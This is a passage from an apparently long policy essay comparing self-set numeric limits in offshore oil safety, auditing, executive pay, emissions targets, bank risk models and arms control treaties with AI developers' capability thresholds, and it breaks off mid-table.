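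The choice of unit also matters. Norwegian companies have begun to install platforms that have very few safety systems and no permanent crew, only workers who visit a few times a year. According to Vinnem, the companies seem to argue that a higher risk during visits is tolerable because the visits are short. If such a platform had a FAR of 50, someone who spent 50 hours a year there would have a yearly risk of 1 in 40,000, much lower than a regular platform worker's risk at a FAR of 10. But a member of a maintenance crew that travels from one of these platforms to the next might spend 1,500 hours a year on them, and would then have a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,300.

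Vinnem objects that workers should be equally well protected however long they stay. A limit per hour would enforce this, but a limit per person per year might not, so a company that can choose the unit can loosen its limit without changing the number. These platforms are also the unconventional designs for which a high limit is useful. The companies' limits may therefore start to matter after decades of hardly mattering.

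### Britain's duty to go further

Britain rebuilt its offshore rules after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. An operator there must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. There is also an upper limit on risk that no installation may exceed, and an operator that meets this limit must still reduce risk until it is ALARP.

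The British regulator's general framework divides risk into three regions. Risk in the top region is unacceptable, whatever the benefits. In the middle region it is tolerable if the company has met the ALARP duty, and in the bottom region it is broadly acceptable. Vinnem reports separate upper limits for existing and new installations, but gives the looser one for new installations. He may have reversed them, since designing safety into a new platform normally costs less than adding it to an old one.

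In the invented example, moving from the improved design to the safest one costs another $35 million and avoids $30 million of expected harm to society. The change would narrowly fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the operator would probably have to make it, because $35 million isn't grossly out of proportion to $30 million. If the operator counted only its own losses, the benefit would be $12 million, and the change would be much easier to refuse.

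Norway imposes a similar duty but requires less paperwork. A British operator must document the measures it considered, including those it rejected, and how it plans to carry out the rest. British courts have also given the duty a clearer legal meaning. Vinnem considers the documentation one of the British system's strengths, because an inspector can see what a company decided not to do.

ALARP has often disappointed in Norwegian practice. Companies tend to look for extra measures only after they have settled on a design and checked it against their limits. By then even a simple change is expensive, so they can reject it as unreasonable. Some companies have used cost-benefit analysis to argue that they needn't adopt a precaution that is already accepted practice, which Vinnem calls "negative ALARP". The duty also depends on somebody wanting to find improvements.

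Offshore safety improved considerably in both countries after their disasters, so the overall record doesn't show which approach works better. But the British duty addresses a specific weakness of self-set limits, because a company can't end the discussion by pointing to a lax number it chose itself.

### Tighten the limits or drop them?

Abrahamsen and colleagues don't firmly recommend one approach, but they are skeptical of numeric limits. They think such limits are useful mainly when engineers know a system moderately well. If engineers know it very well, they can follow established standards. If they know little, a calculated probability leaves out much of the uncertainty, and a company should concentrate on designs that can withstand surprises. A numeric limit may even reduce safety if it draws money away from more useful measures.

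Vinnem thinks this is too dismissive of numbers. New designs often combine familiar parts, for which there are data, and analysts can add a margin for what they don't know. When they compare two designs, some of the uncertainty affects both equally and cancels out. This reply is convincing for a new arrangement of pumps and pipes. It is less helpful for an AI model with an ability that no earlier model had, though comparing two sets of safeguards for the same model might still work.

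According to both reports, limits have some value as a minimum. They give contractors a clear target, make decisions more consistent, and can stop a manager from trading safety for short-term savings. Vinnem also warns that a system with only general duties would require the regulator to judge each case separately, and would make it easier for companies to disguise financial decisions as safety decisions. He had proposed replacing the limits with ALARP in a 2007 book with Aven. He changed his mind because a more varied and cost-conscious group had replaced the large operators of that time, which were fairly willing to pay for extra safety.

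Vinnem would prefer that operators present their limits, and the principles for updating them, in the development plan for a new field, and that the regulator refuse plans whose limits are too lax. The regulator could also set the level itself or tie it to accident statistics. His second choice is to keep the current rules and have inspectors challenge outdated limits, which could start within months. Havtil notes that Vinnem wrote the report on Preventor's own initiative. Vinnem expected companies to resist anything that looked like tightening.

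The regulator then commissioned *Risikoakseptkriterier* (Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2023), which compared four options: dropping the requirement for numeric criteria, having the regulator set a few of them, keeping the present system with better methods, and making the criteria stricter over time at levels the regulator sets. Aven and colleagues found no option clearly best and declined to rank the four, because a ranking depends on how much weight one gives to goals such as flexibility and consistency. They note that this could be read as a case for keeping the present system, since any large change is costly and risky.

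They are still quite critical of the present system, which they say cements the existing level of safety and does little to encourage improvement. Stricter limits would encourage more improvement, but might also lead to a "game" with numbers, in which companies improve their calculations instead of their platforms. Such limits could raise the worst platforms to an acceptable level while discouraging new ideas at the best ones. Aven has criticized numeric limits for years, and the report acknowledges that the strictest option would have scored better if its authors believed analysts could measure risk objectively and precisely.

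One alternative they describe is a limit with no number. A company would have to argue that its risk is no higher than the level already established in the industry, taking into account the strength of the evidence and the possibility of surprises. Unlike a FAR of 10, this limit would tighten automatically as the industry improved. But it asks a company only to match current practice, and Vinnem criticizes a similar industry project for encouraging companies to settle for "good enough".

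Havtil says its further work on the criteria is based partly on the comparison. The rule has not changed since January 2018, before any of the three reports.

### How close is the comparison with AI?

Norwegian operators set their limits more for the regulator than for the public. Under the rule, they must use the limits in their analyses but don't have to publish them, which puts them close to the private case in the cost model described earlier. The Norwegian record therefore shows that companies can state a number for decades without tightening it, but not whether publishing the number would have changed their choice.

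Offshore companies also have accident data. Vinnem could show that a fatal accident rate (FAR) of 10 was a lax limit because other people had counted deaths and hours worked for decades. Even so, the mismatch between the limit and the data lasted about 20 years before it attracted much attention. No comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by AI, so a developer's limit on that risk could be ten times too high and no one could show it.

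The safety improvements must have come from something other than the companies' limits, such as the regulator's design limits, the compulsory equipment, or better technology and working methods. An AI developer with a lax threshold might likewise behave much better than the threshold requires. But American AI companies face few fixed technical requirements like those that protected Norwegian crews from the effects of a lax limit.

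Norwegian platforms moved further below their limits as they became safer, so operators seldom had to choose between keeping a limit and building what they wanted. But AI models get closer to their developers' thresholds as they improve, which gives developers a reason, absent for most Norwegian operators, to loosen those thresholds.

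## What happens when a company's private number has to be made public?

Norway's oil companies had to state their risk limits but didn't have to publish them. British auditors are a better test of publication because they already set a private threshold for every audit before 2013, when they had to start publishing it in their reports. The evidence on American bonus targets, corporate emissions targets and banks' risk estimates is less direct, but it covers things the audit evidence doesn't, such as what happens when a company misses its number or can choose how to calculate it.

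### The error an auditor will overlook

An auditor can't check every transaction in a large company's accounts, so before starting, the auditor decides how big an error would have to be to influence the people who rely on them. Auditors call this amount materiality and usually calculate it as a percentage of a benchmark, most often 5% of profit before tax, which is £5 million for a company with a profit of £100 million. A higher, or looser, figure means the auditor tests less. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, in *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements*, used confidential American data and found that when materiality was looser, auditors proposed a lower amount of corrections and companies were more likely to have to restate their accounts later.

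The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, examined the internal guidance of six large firms in 2013 and again four years later. The FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) found that four of the six had lowered the percentages of profit they allowed. One had widened its range by raising the maximum, which was still below some other firms'. The firm the FRC had considered the most "aggressive" in 2013 was now the most prudent of the four biggest. It chose less than 5% in about half of the audits where it used profit as the benchmark.

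The FRC had no comparison group, and other things changed at the same time, so publication may not explain this apparent success. The FRC had just told the firms to improve their guidance. Large companies also had to start putting their audits out to tender at least every ten years, and their audit committees (the board members who oversee the audit) gained more influence over who won.

Publication let people compare thresholds. Of the 36 audit committee chairs the FRC spoke to, four had judged their own auditor's threshold against those in competitors' reports. One committee persuaded its auditor to lower the threshold and paid a higher fee as a result. Investors told the FRC that they typically expected a threshold of no more than 5% of profit, so an auditor who set a higher one would need to explain why.

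Audit firms still differed widely. For a company with a profit of £100 million, three of the eight firms in the 2017 review allowed materiality of at most £5 million, while four allowed up to £10 million. Most of the investors the FRC consulted said that investors understood materiality poorly. Many wrongly believed that all audit firms calculated it the same way.

### A lower percentage of what?

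In *Audit materiality and cost of debt*, De Ines Anton and Nguyen collected 5,316 of these disclosures from 1,136 companies in the UK and Ireland between 2013 and 2020. The percentages fell steadily and became more alike. But materiality rose rapidly as a share of companies' total assets, so auditors were prepared to overlook larger errors relative to company size.

An auditor can publish a lower percentage and still tolerate larger errors by changing the benchmark. Suppose a company has revenue of £1 billion and a profit of £100 million. If its auditor moves from 5% of profit to 1% of revenue, the published percentage falls by four-fifths, but the error the auditor will overlook doubles from £5 million to £10 million.

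A change in the sample could also explain much of this, since smaller companies on London's Alternative Investment Market (AIM) came under the rule only from 2017. Small companies are more likely to have little or no profit, so their auditors more often base the threshold on revenue. The percentage is then low, but the amount can be high relative to assets. Neither trend is good evidence that auditors became stricter or laxer.

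Auditors can raise the benchmark more subtly by using "adjusted" profit, which leaves out certain costs. If a company reports a £100 million profit after writing off £40 million, an auditor who adds the write-off back can set materiality at 5% of £140 million, which is £7 million, or 7% of reported profit. Auditing standards allow such adjustments for exceptional items. In 2013 the FRC objected that auditors were also leaving out recurring costs, and in 2017 it found all the firms still doing so without clear justification.

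Adjusted profit was by then a more common benchmark than reported profit. *Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports* (2022) examined the reports of 328 large listed companies for 2015 and found similar benchmark choices in 2020. Seven years of publishing the benchmarks in audit reports apparently did little to change this habit.

### Did publication improve audits or punish lax ones?

From 2013, British auditors had to write a longer audit report that included their materiality threshold. *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) compared companies that had to adopt the new report with companies that didn't, over the four years around the change, to study its usefulness to investors and its effects on audit fees and quality. In *The consequences of expanded audit reports for small and risky companies*,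 Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2025) write that studies of the first wave of companies had concluded that the reports added little of value. Those studies tested the whole report, so they can't rule out a small effect from the threshold alone.

Lenders may have paid more attention. De Ines Anton and Nguyen followed 180 companies for two years before and after the change. They compared most of the companies with the fifth whose newly published thresholds were highest relative to their assets. The high-threshold companies' borrowing costs rose relative to the others', but only among companies that paid above-median audit fees for their size. They suggest that lenders had taken a high fee as a sign of a thorough audit, then learned that the audit was less thorough than they had thought.

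This is the most direct evidence that publishing a lax threshold can cost a company money, but it is fragile. The researchers found no relationship between materiality as a share of assets and the interest margin when they looked at 392 individual loans instead of costs estimated from company accounts.

Shareholders seem to have reacted as well. *Mandatorily Disclosed Materiality Thresholds, their Determinants, and their Association with Earnings Multiples* found that investors paid different amounts for each pound of earnings at high- and low-threshold companies, and that this gap narrowed after disclosure. Perhaps investors had been guessing at the thresholds and had guessed partly wrong.

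A company's auditor sets the threshold, but if lenders do penalize lax thresholds, they penalize the company. The company then has a reason to push its auditor for a stricter one. An AI developer sets its own threshold, so it has no auditor to push.

### Bonus targets that would help competitors

American companies became subject to a similar rule for executive pay on November 7, 2006, according to the SEC's *Staff Observations in the Review of Executive Compensation Disclosure*. A company had to publish its performance targets if they were an important part of how it paid its executives, but it could leave out a confidential target if disclosure would cause competitive harm. It also didn't have to invent a number for an inherently subjective measure, such as the chief executive's leadership, according to the SEC guidance in PwC's *Section 118 Item 402 b*.

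Companies used the exemption heavily. The New York Times' *If the Pay Fix Is in, Good Luck Finding It* (2008) reported a study by the pay consultant James Reda, which found that only 41% of companies had followed the disclosure rule in 2006. Many claimed that disclosure would harm them competitively. Some argued that rivals could hire away executives who had missed their targets and received no bonus that year. Reda thought this argument was weak and suspected that companies wanted to keep their flexibility over bonuses. The 41% figure doesn't show how many of the companies that didn't follow the rule had a genuine claim to the exemption.

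A company that withheld a target still had to explain how hard it would be to reach. Some called their targets "challenging but achievable", which could describe almost any target, and a senior SEC official complained that such wording was of no use to investors. Compliance Week reported that SEC staff then asked companies to publish their targets or show that doing so would cause harm, and often asked for more specific statements about difficulty.

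The targets that companies did publish were fairly easy. In *Beating the Target*, Kim and Yang (2010) studied the bonus plans of chief executives at S&P 500 companies in the first three years after the rule. They found that companies tended to choose measures that fluctuated less and on which they had already outperformed their industry. Targets for earnings per share were consistently low. But almost nobody outside the companies knew the earlier targets, so Kim and Yang couldn't tell whether disclosure had made targets easier or harder. Their results show only that companies could keep publishing easy targets.

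There is better before-and-after evidence that disclosure changed what companies measured. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Bloomfield studied industries in which companies compete mainly on how much they produce. After the rule, large companies in these industries began tying executives' pay to revenue. Smaller companies didn't, and neither did companies in industries that compete mainly on price.

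Bloomfield's explanation is that companies were trying to influence their rivals. An executive who earns more when revenue rises will want to sell more, even at some cost to profit. A competitor that knows this may produce less, but it can know only if the pay plan is public. Disclosure thus gave these companies a new reason to tie pay to revenue, unrelated to informing shareholders. AI developers also read their competitors' safety frameworks, and could infer from a threshold how readily a competitor will delay a release.

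### Emissions targets that disappeared

Companies usually volunteer their emissions targets, so these targets are a poor test of compulsory disclosure. But many have now reached their deadlines, so they can show what happens after a company publishes a number. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025, *Nature Climate Change*) covers 1,041 companies with targets for 2020. It draws on companies' reports to CDP, a nonprofit that collects climate data, and includes only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's emissions from its own operations or purchased energy.

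By 2021, 633 companies (61%) had met their targets, 88 (9%) had reported missing them, and 320 (31%) had stopped reporting on them without disclosing the outcome. When 2020 arrived, the financial statements of Finnair, Finland's national airline, no longer mentioned its target for that year. The airline had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

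Some companies replaced the target they dropped with a more ambitious one, so not all of them were hiding a failure. But of the dropped targets whose results Jiang and colleagues could calculate from reported emissions, about 63% would have failed. The pandemic doesn't explain the disappearances, since only 15% of them happened in 2020.

News media covered only three of the 88 failures. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that had failed, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. On average, failure had no detectable effect on a company's share price, its environmental ratings, the tone of its press coverage or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. When companies first announced these targets, however, their ratings and press coverage had improved.

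In the cost model described earlier, replacing a strict published threshold with a lax one was worthwhile only if people forgave the change fairly easily. For emissions targets, forgiveness was mostly unnecessary because most people never found out.

The few companies that suffered may have suffered because they admitted their failures. Three failures reached the news, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three companies had admitted them. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% and FedEx's fell 4.2% relative to what the market would predict, and both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two drops in share price don't prove much, but a company deciding whether to admit a failure would probably notice them.

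Mandatory reporting doesn't seem to have stopped companies from dropping their targets. In countries that required environmental disclosure, 57% of companies met their targets and 34% dropped them. Elsewhere, 71% met them and 22% dropped them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find dropping a target less damaging than missing it. They also suggest that companies in countries without such rules may have reported successes less accurately, which would explain part of the difference. The countries also differ in many other ways.

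### Were the targets easy?

The emissions evidence doesn't show that companies generally pick easy targets. The 2020 targets averaged a cut of about 24%, and Jiang and colleagues found no relationship between a target's ambition and whether the company missed it. An older study of CDP data, *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion*, found that companies with harder targets completed a larger share of them. This effect was weaker where companies offered money for reaching the target.

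Companies with good plans for cutting emissions may choose harder targets, so the study can't show that a hard target makes a company try harder. Nobody knows how far these companies would have cut their emissions without a target, so it's also unclear whether a given target was easy.

More recent targets don't look easy. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025 and that many of these targets are at risk. A company may still risk little by announcing a hard target if the deadline is decades away and it can drop the target later.

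*Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), a study of 2,417 announcements, found that share prices fell after companies announced targets, and fell further when the announcements were more credible. Companies whose share prices fell the most later cut their emissions more. So investors seem to have believed the credible promises and expected them to cost money. If investors in AI companies reacted the same way, a developer would lose more by publishing a threshold they believed it would keep than by publishing one they doubted.

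### Banks that estimate their own risk

Large banks that trade securities must hold capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) against the risk of those trades, which they estimate with their own models. The standard estimate, called value at risk, is a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators multiply a ten-day version of this figure by at least three to set the bank's required capital, so a lower estimate saves the bank money immediately.

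To discourage banks from understating their risk, regulators count the days on which a bank loses more than its estimate. A bank with up to four such breaches in a year is in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, and ten or more put it in the red zone. The multiplier rises with the number of breaches and is capped at four.

Suppose a bank's true ten-day figure is $100 million, so it should hold $300 million. If it reports $80 million, it holds only $240 million. Even if it is later caught and regulators apply the maximum multiplier to the same low estimate, it has to hold $320 million, $20 million more than an honest bank. Regulators would also examine it more closely, but a bank that is short of capital might accept that to hold $60 million less now.

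*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks behave like this, using 497 quarterly observations of large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. A bank with accurate estimates should have about 0.63 breaches in a quarter with 63 trading days, however risky its trades are, because a bank with riskier trades should report a higher figure.

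Banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to what accurate estimates would produce. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (a measure of how much capital typically varied), it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, an increase more than twice the average. The comparison accounted for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that hit them all at once.

A bank in trouble may exceed its estimates because its model is bad, even if it has no intent to mislead. A bank that failed to see the danger in the financial crisis, for instance, would have both lost capital and exceeded its estimates. Begley and colleagues address this objection by comparing banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones, which falls between four breaches and five. A bank just below the boundary has a strong reason to avoid another breach, while a bank just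 above it has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below. Model quality seems unlikely to change sharply enough between four breaches and five to explain that difference.

Banks understated their risk only some of the time. From 2002 to 2006 they averaged just 0.09 breaches a quarter, about a seventh of the expected number, so if anything their risk estimates were too high. The average rose to 1.52 during the crisis of 2007 to 2009. The link between low capital and breaches was also stronger when the financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate figures.

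A bank can lower its risk estimate without falsifying any data, through its choices about how much past data to use, how to simulate future losses and how volatile it expects markets to be. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on banks' choices by hand and found that the method systematically affected the reported risk. Banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Begley and colleagues found that the estimates of banks with little capital responded less to recent market volatility. Each of these choices might be defensible on its own, which makes it hard for a regulator to prove that a bank is deliberately understating its risk.

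### Which case is most like an AI capability threshold?

The four numbers differ in how much outsiders can do with them.

| Number | Who checks it | What a bad result costs | Can outsiders judge how strict it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit materiality | Audit committees and the FRC | A lax threshold may raise the client's borrowing costs | Partly, since percentages are easy to compare but benchmarks differ |
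| Bonus targets | The company's board; SEC staff check the disclosure | Executives can lose their bonuses | Partly, if the company publishes the target |
| Emissions targets | Mostly the company | Usually nothing | With difficulty, because they would need to know what the company would have done anyway |
| Banks' risk estimates | Regulators, against daily losses | More capital and closer scrutiny | Not in advance, but later losses show whether an estimate was too low |

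The banking result fits capability thresholds best. A bank's estimate determines how much capital it must hold, and an AI developer's test result determines whether it must add safeguards. In both cases the company runs the calculation, has wide discretion over the method, and pays more if the answer is high. A developer chooses the questions, decides how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and judges whether the answers amount to "meaningful uplift". If developers behave like banks, they will test fairly honestly when safeguards are cheap or ready, and least reliably when safeguards would delay an important release.

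Developers also face a weaker check than banks do. A bank's estimate can be compared with its actual profit or loss on about 250 days a year, and regulators still needed a year of results to see a pattern. A developer that wrongly concludes that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon may never find out. The closest equivalent to a breach would be an outside tester getting the released model to do something the developer's tests had indicated it couldn't, and nobody counts such cases in a standard way.

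The comparison with banks is imperfect because regulators decide how much capital a bank must hold for a given level of risk, while an AI developer also chooses the level at which its duties begin. British auditors similarly chose their own thresholds, and some became stricter after 2013, when clients and investors could compare their percentages with a familiar 5%. Readers of AI safety frameworks have no such figure. A developer that states its thresholds in words is more like a company with an emissions target. Readers struggle to tell whether such a target is strict and may not notice if the company drops it.

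California's SB 53 reduces that last problem by requiring developers to publicly justify material changes to their frameworks. It helps much less if a developer keeps the threshold but chooses a weaker test.

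## What have numeric limits and red lines done in arms control?

Auditors and banks mostly answer to regulators and investors, whereas governments that sign an arms control agreement are watched for cheating by rivals who often have their own plans for getting around the limits. A numeric limit that both sides accept can restrain them, but it can also become a target that both build up to, or shift the competition to something the agreement doesn't count.

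### The 10,000-ton cruiser

In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the total tonnage of battleships each could keep. Cruisers were smaller, faster ships that scouted for the fleet and protected trade. Under the treaty text in the archive of the National Library of New Zealand, no signatory could build a cruiser above 10,000 tons or give it guns larger than 8 inches. The treaty did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*.

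Exceeding the limit even slightly had severe consequences. A ship above either figure counted as a capital ship, the category that included battleships, and the signatories had agreed to build almost no capital ships for ten years. A navy that was free to build a cruiser at the limit could therefore be barred from building one 100 tons heavier.

Most new cruisers were well below 10,000 tons. The American ones then under construction displaced 7,500 tons and the French ones 8,000, according to *Treaty Cruiser*, a page on GlobalSecurity.org. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) explains that the negotiators based the 10,000-ton limit on Britain's unusually large Hawkins class, and that navies soon adopted it as the standard for new cruisers. They had good reason to, since a navy that built a 7,500-ton cruiser had to expect it to meet a 10,000-ton one in battle.

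The Pensacola, the first American cruiser of the new type, accidentally came out about 900 tons under the limit because its designers had been so careful to save weight. Japan's Myoko class exceeded the limit at nearly 11,000 tons, as did Italy's Zara class at more than 11,000, while both governments kept reporting 10,000. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, but when one of the Italian ships, the Gorizia, needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936, the British could see that it was too heavy.

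It's hard to say how much of the growth in cruiser size the limit caused. As with the credit card lenders at the legal maximum, the limit could have pushed sizes up or held them down, and it probably did both. In the early 1920s it gave navies a common size well above what most of them were building. But after the limits lapsed, the United States built cruisers of more than 13,000 tons, so by then the 10,000-ton limit had been holding sizes down.

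Navies also looked for gaps in the treaty's categories. The treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, and smaller carriers didn't count toward a navy's allowance, so in 1929 Japan began building the Ryujo to fit below that size. The signatories closed the gap the next year in the London Naval Treaty, before Japan had finished the ship.

The London treaty also capped the total tonnage of cruisers. It divided them by gun size into heavy and light, and EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the allowances:

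| | Heavy cruisers (tons) | Light cruisers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 | 143,500 |
| Britain | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 108,400 | 100,450 |

The new dividing line between heavy and light cruisers was a gun calibre of about 6 inches. Navies soon built light cruisers as big as the heavy ones, with as many as fifteen of the smaller guns. Japan designed its Mogami-class cruisers so that it could later replace their guns with 8-inch ones, and did so shortly before the Second World War.

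### Counting launchers while warheads multiplied

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) with a treaty on missile defenses and an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for offensive missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep 1,054 silos for land-based missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618. Each could also replace older launchers with launch tubes on submarines, which would let the United States go from 656 tubes to as many as 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to as many as 950.

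Neither side had agreed to limit the number of warheads on a missile. The United States hadn't added any strategic missiles since 1967, but it was fitting its existing ones with MIRVs, sets of warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. Russian Life (2007) notes that this gave the United States a lead in warheads, even though the Soviet Union had more missiles.

By the late 1970s, 550 of the 1,710 American missiles were land-based missiles with three warheads each, and 496 were submarine missiles with about ten each. If each of the others counts as one, the total comes to roughly 7,300 warheads, more than four times what the same number of launchers would have carried with one warhead each.

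The United States had begun deploying MIRVs before it signed the freeze, so this growth can't be attributed to the freeze. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from that month, says the country had "no ongoing program but MIRV", no intention of building more land-based missiles, and no new submarine missile due until the 1980s. Soviet forces were growing, so the freeze limited what the Soviet Union was building while the United States gave up almost nothing it had planned to build.

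According to the notes, American negotiators had also tried to limit the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but the Soviet Union had in effect refused through its counterproposals. The Americans had already tested their MIRVs, so a ban on testing would have preserved their lead. The Soviets preferred a ban on production that still allowed testing, which would have let them catch up.

Launchers were also much easier to count than warheads. A satellite can photograph a silo or a submarine under construction, but the photograph doesn't show how many warheads each missile carries. Legislators chose training compute for AI partly because it is easier to measure, but like a launcher count, it is only an indirect measure of the danger.

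The entry *SALT Treaties* on Encyclopedia.com says the agreement placed only modest limits on strategic missiles and wasn't significant as arms control. It also notes that the agreement left out bombers, another area of American strength. That judgment seems fair for the total size of the arsenals, although the agreement's freeze did stop the Soviet Union from digging new silos.

Negotiators were slow to add the missing limits. At Vladivostok in November 1974, the two leaders agreed on a framework that limited each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could be MIRV systems, which carry several warheads each, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The framework still didn't limit the number of warheads, and at ten warheads each, 1,320 missiles could carry 13,200. The two countries didn't agree on a limit for total strategic warheads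 until 1991.

### Iran's announced crossings

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough material for a bomb, which analysts call breakout time. They turned this goal into limits that inspectors could check. The deal barred Iran for 15 years from enriching uranium above 3.67% or holding more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The percentage is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Brewer and Nephew (2019), in *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy*, add that the deal gave inspectors better access to the whole process of making nuclear fuel.

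Iran stayed within both limits for more than three years. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. A year later, Iran began to abandon its commitments in steps, usually announcing each one in advance.

| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Announces that it will stop observing the limit on its stockpile |
| July 2019 | Passes 300 kilograms, then enriches to about 4.5% |
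| September 2019 | Drops the limits on centrifuge research |
| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at Fordow, a site inside a mountain |
| January 2020 | Drops the limit on the number of centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20% |
| February 2021 | Reduces inspectors' access |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60% |

When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first confirmed that Iran had passed the 300-kilogram limit on its enriched uranium stockpile, it was only about 1% over, an excess with no military value. CSIS's *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* interprets Iran's early steps as a signal that it would not give in to sanctions without seeking leverage of its own. A commentary from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy gives the same interpretation and notes that Iran's president had not threatened to reduce inspectors' access, which could have let the IAEA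 detect a rush to build a bomb within days. According to the commentary, a covert "sneakout" at secret sites was a more likely route to a bomb.

The precision of the limits helped Iran send this signal. It could choose a breach large enough for everyone to notice but too small to justify a war. If the deal had limited Iran to "civilian levels" of enrichment, inspectors would have had more trouble confirming that Iran complied. Enrichment to 4.5% might not have counted as a breach, since power stations use uranium enriched to about that level.

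The Trump administration responded with its own red line, which Brewer and Nephew describe in *The new red line on Iran will fail* as treating any reduction in the one-year breakout time as unacceptable. Analysts can't observe breakout time directly, so they calculate it from the stockpile, the number and type of centrifuges, and assumptions about how well the centrifuges would run. A few extra kilograms of enriched uranium shorten it slightly, so Iran could cross the line repeatedly by amounts too small for any president to fight over.

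By May 2024, Iran had 751.3 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20% and 142.1 kilograms enriched to 60%, according to IAEA figures in *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024), a report for an institute that favors a firm American red line. By the IAEA's usual yardstick, about 42 kilograms at 60% is enough for one weapon after further enrichment, so Iran's 60% stock was enough for three. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

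The limits held while both sides kept the bargain, and they made the breach obvious, but they couldn't make anyone respond to it. Lebovic (2016) raises a more basic objection in *Red Lines and Green Lights*. He argues that American debates about the Soviet Union concentrated on force balances and treaty loopholes while neglecting what the Soviets wanted, and that a similar preference for tangible indicators confused policy on Iran. Iran's conduct in 2019 partly supports him, because the same 1% breach would have been far more alarming from a country racing to build a bomb. But inspectors can't measure a country's intentions the way they can measure its uranium.

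### Why some lines are easier to hold

A state can draw a red line alone, unlike a treaty limit. *Thin Red Lines* (Guzansky, 2013) compares a red line to a tripwire: a state defines a prohibited act and the retaliation that will follow, to convince an enemy that the act isn't worth it. The economist Thomas Schelling developed much of the theory behind such threats in the 1960s.

As Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, the hardest part of deterrence is communicating one's intentions, and some lines make those intentions much clearer than others.

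Schelling's best-known example is nuclear weapons in a limited war. Everyone understands "no nuclear weapons", but a rule allowing a few leads to endless argument about how many. "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" he asks, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. Rivers and national borders may be militarily unimportant, but they have a similar advantage because both sides can see them and each knows that the other can.

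These are focal points, and they also explain where a retreat stops. In an example from *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a forum summary of Schelling's 1960 book, an army has fallen back 13 kilometers through a city, and its enemy has no reason to think it won't fall back further. If the army stops at the only river, the enemy may believe it means to stay. Round numbers work the same way in bargaining. In Schelling's example, a car salesman who gives $2,507.63 as his lowest possible price invites the customer to bargain him down to $2,500.

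By this reasoning, 3.67% was a poor choice of limit, because nobody would pick that figure unless an agreement specified it. An explicit agreement can make any number conspicuous, and this limit held as long as the agreement did. Once Iran had abandoned the agreement, it had no obvious reason to stop at 4.5%. It did stop for years at 60%, short of the 90% commonly associated with weapons.

The compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations are good focal points, which probably made it easier for legislators to agree on them, but they don't necessarily mark where models become dangerous. Capability thresholds relate more directly to danger but lack an obvious focal point, because the help an AI model gives a would-be bomb maker can increase a little with every release. A comment on the LessWrong post *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* argues that clear red lines are harder to draw because AI progress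 comes from many small improvements, and because a model can score very well on a benchmark long before it poses the kind of danger that would justify a red line.

### How states exploit gray areas

Schelling also described how people can gradually cross a line that has no natural stopping point. Athenarium, a site that summarizes books, quotes his example of a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step seems worth punishing. Strategists call this salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines the term as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis, in which a rival takes something small and leaves the other side to choose between accepting the loss and escalating.

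The political scientist Dan Altman built a theory of red lines around this choice. He argues that challengers look for ways to make gains without openly crossing a line, and that they do best against lines that are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify. All four weaknesses have appeared in arms control, and AI thresholds have closely similar ones.

| Weakness | Example from arms control | Equivalent in AI |
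|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary: nothing important changes at the line | Iran's 300 kilograms | 10^26 operations |
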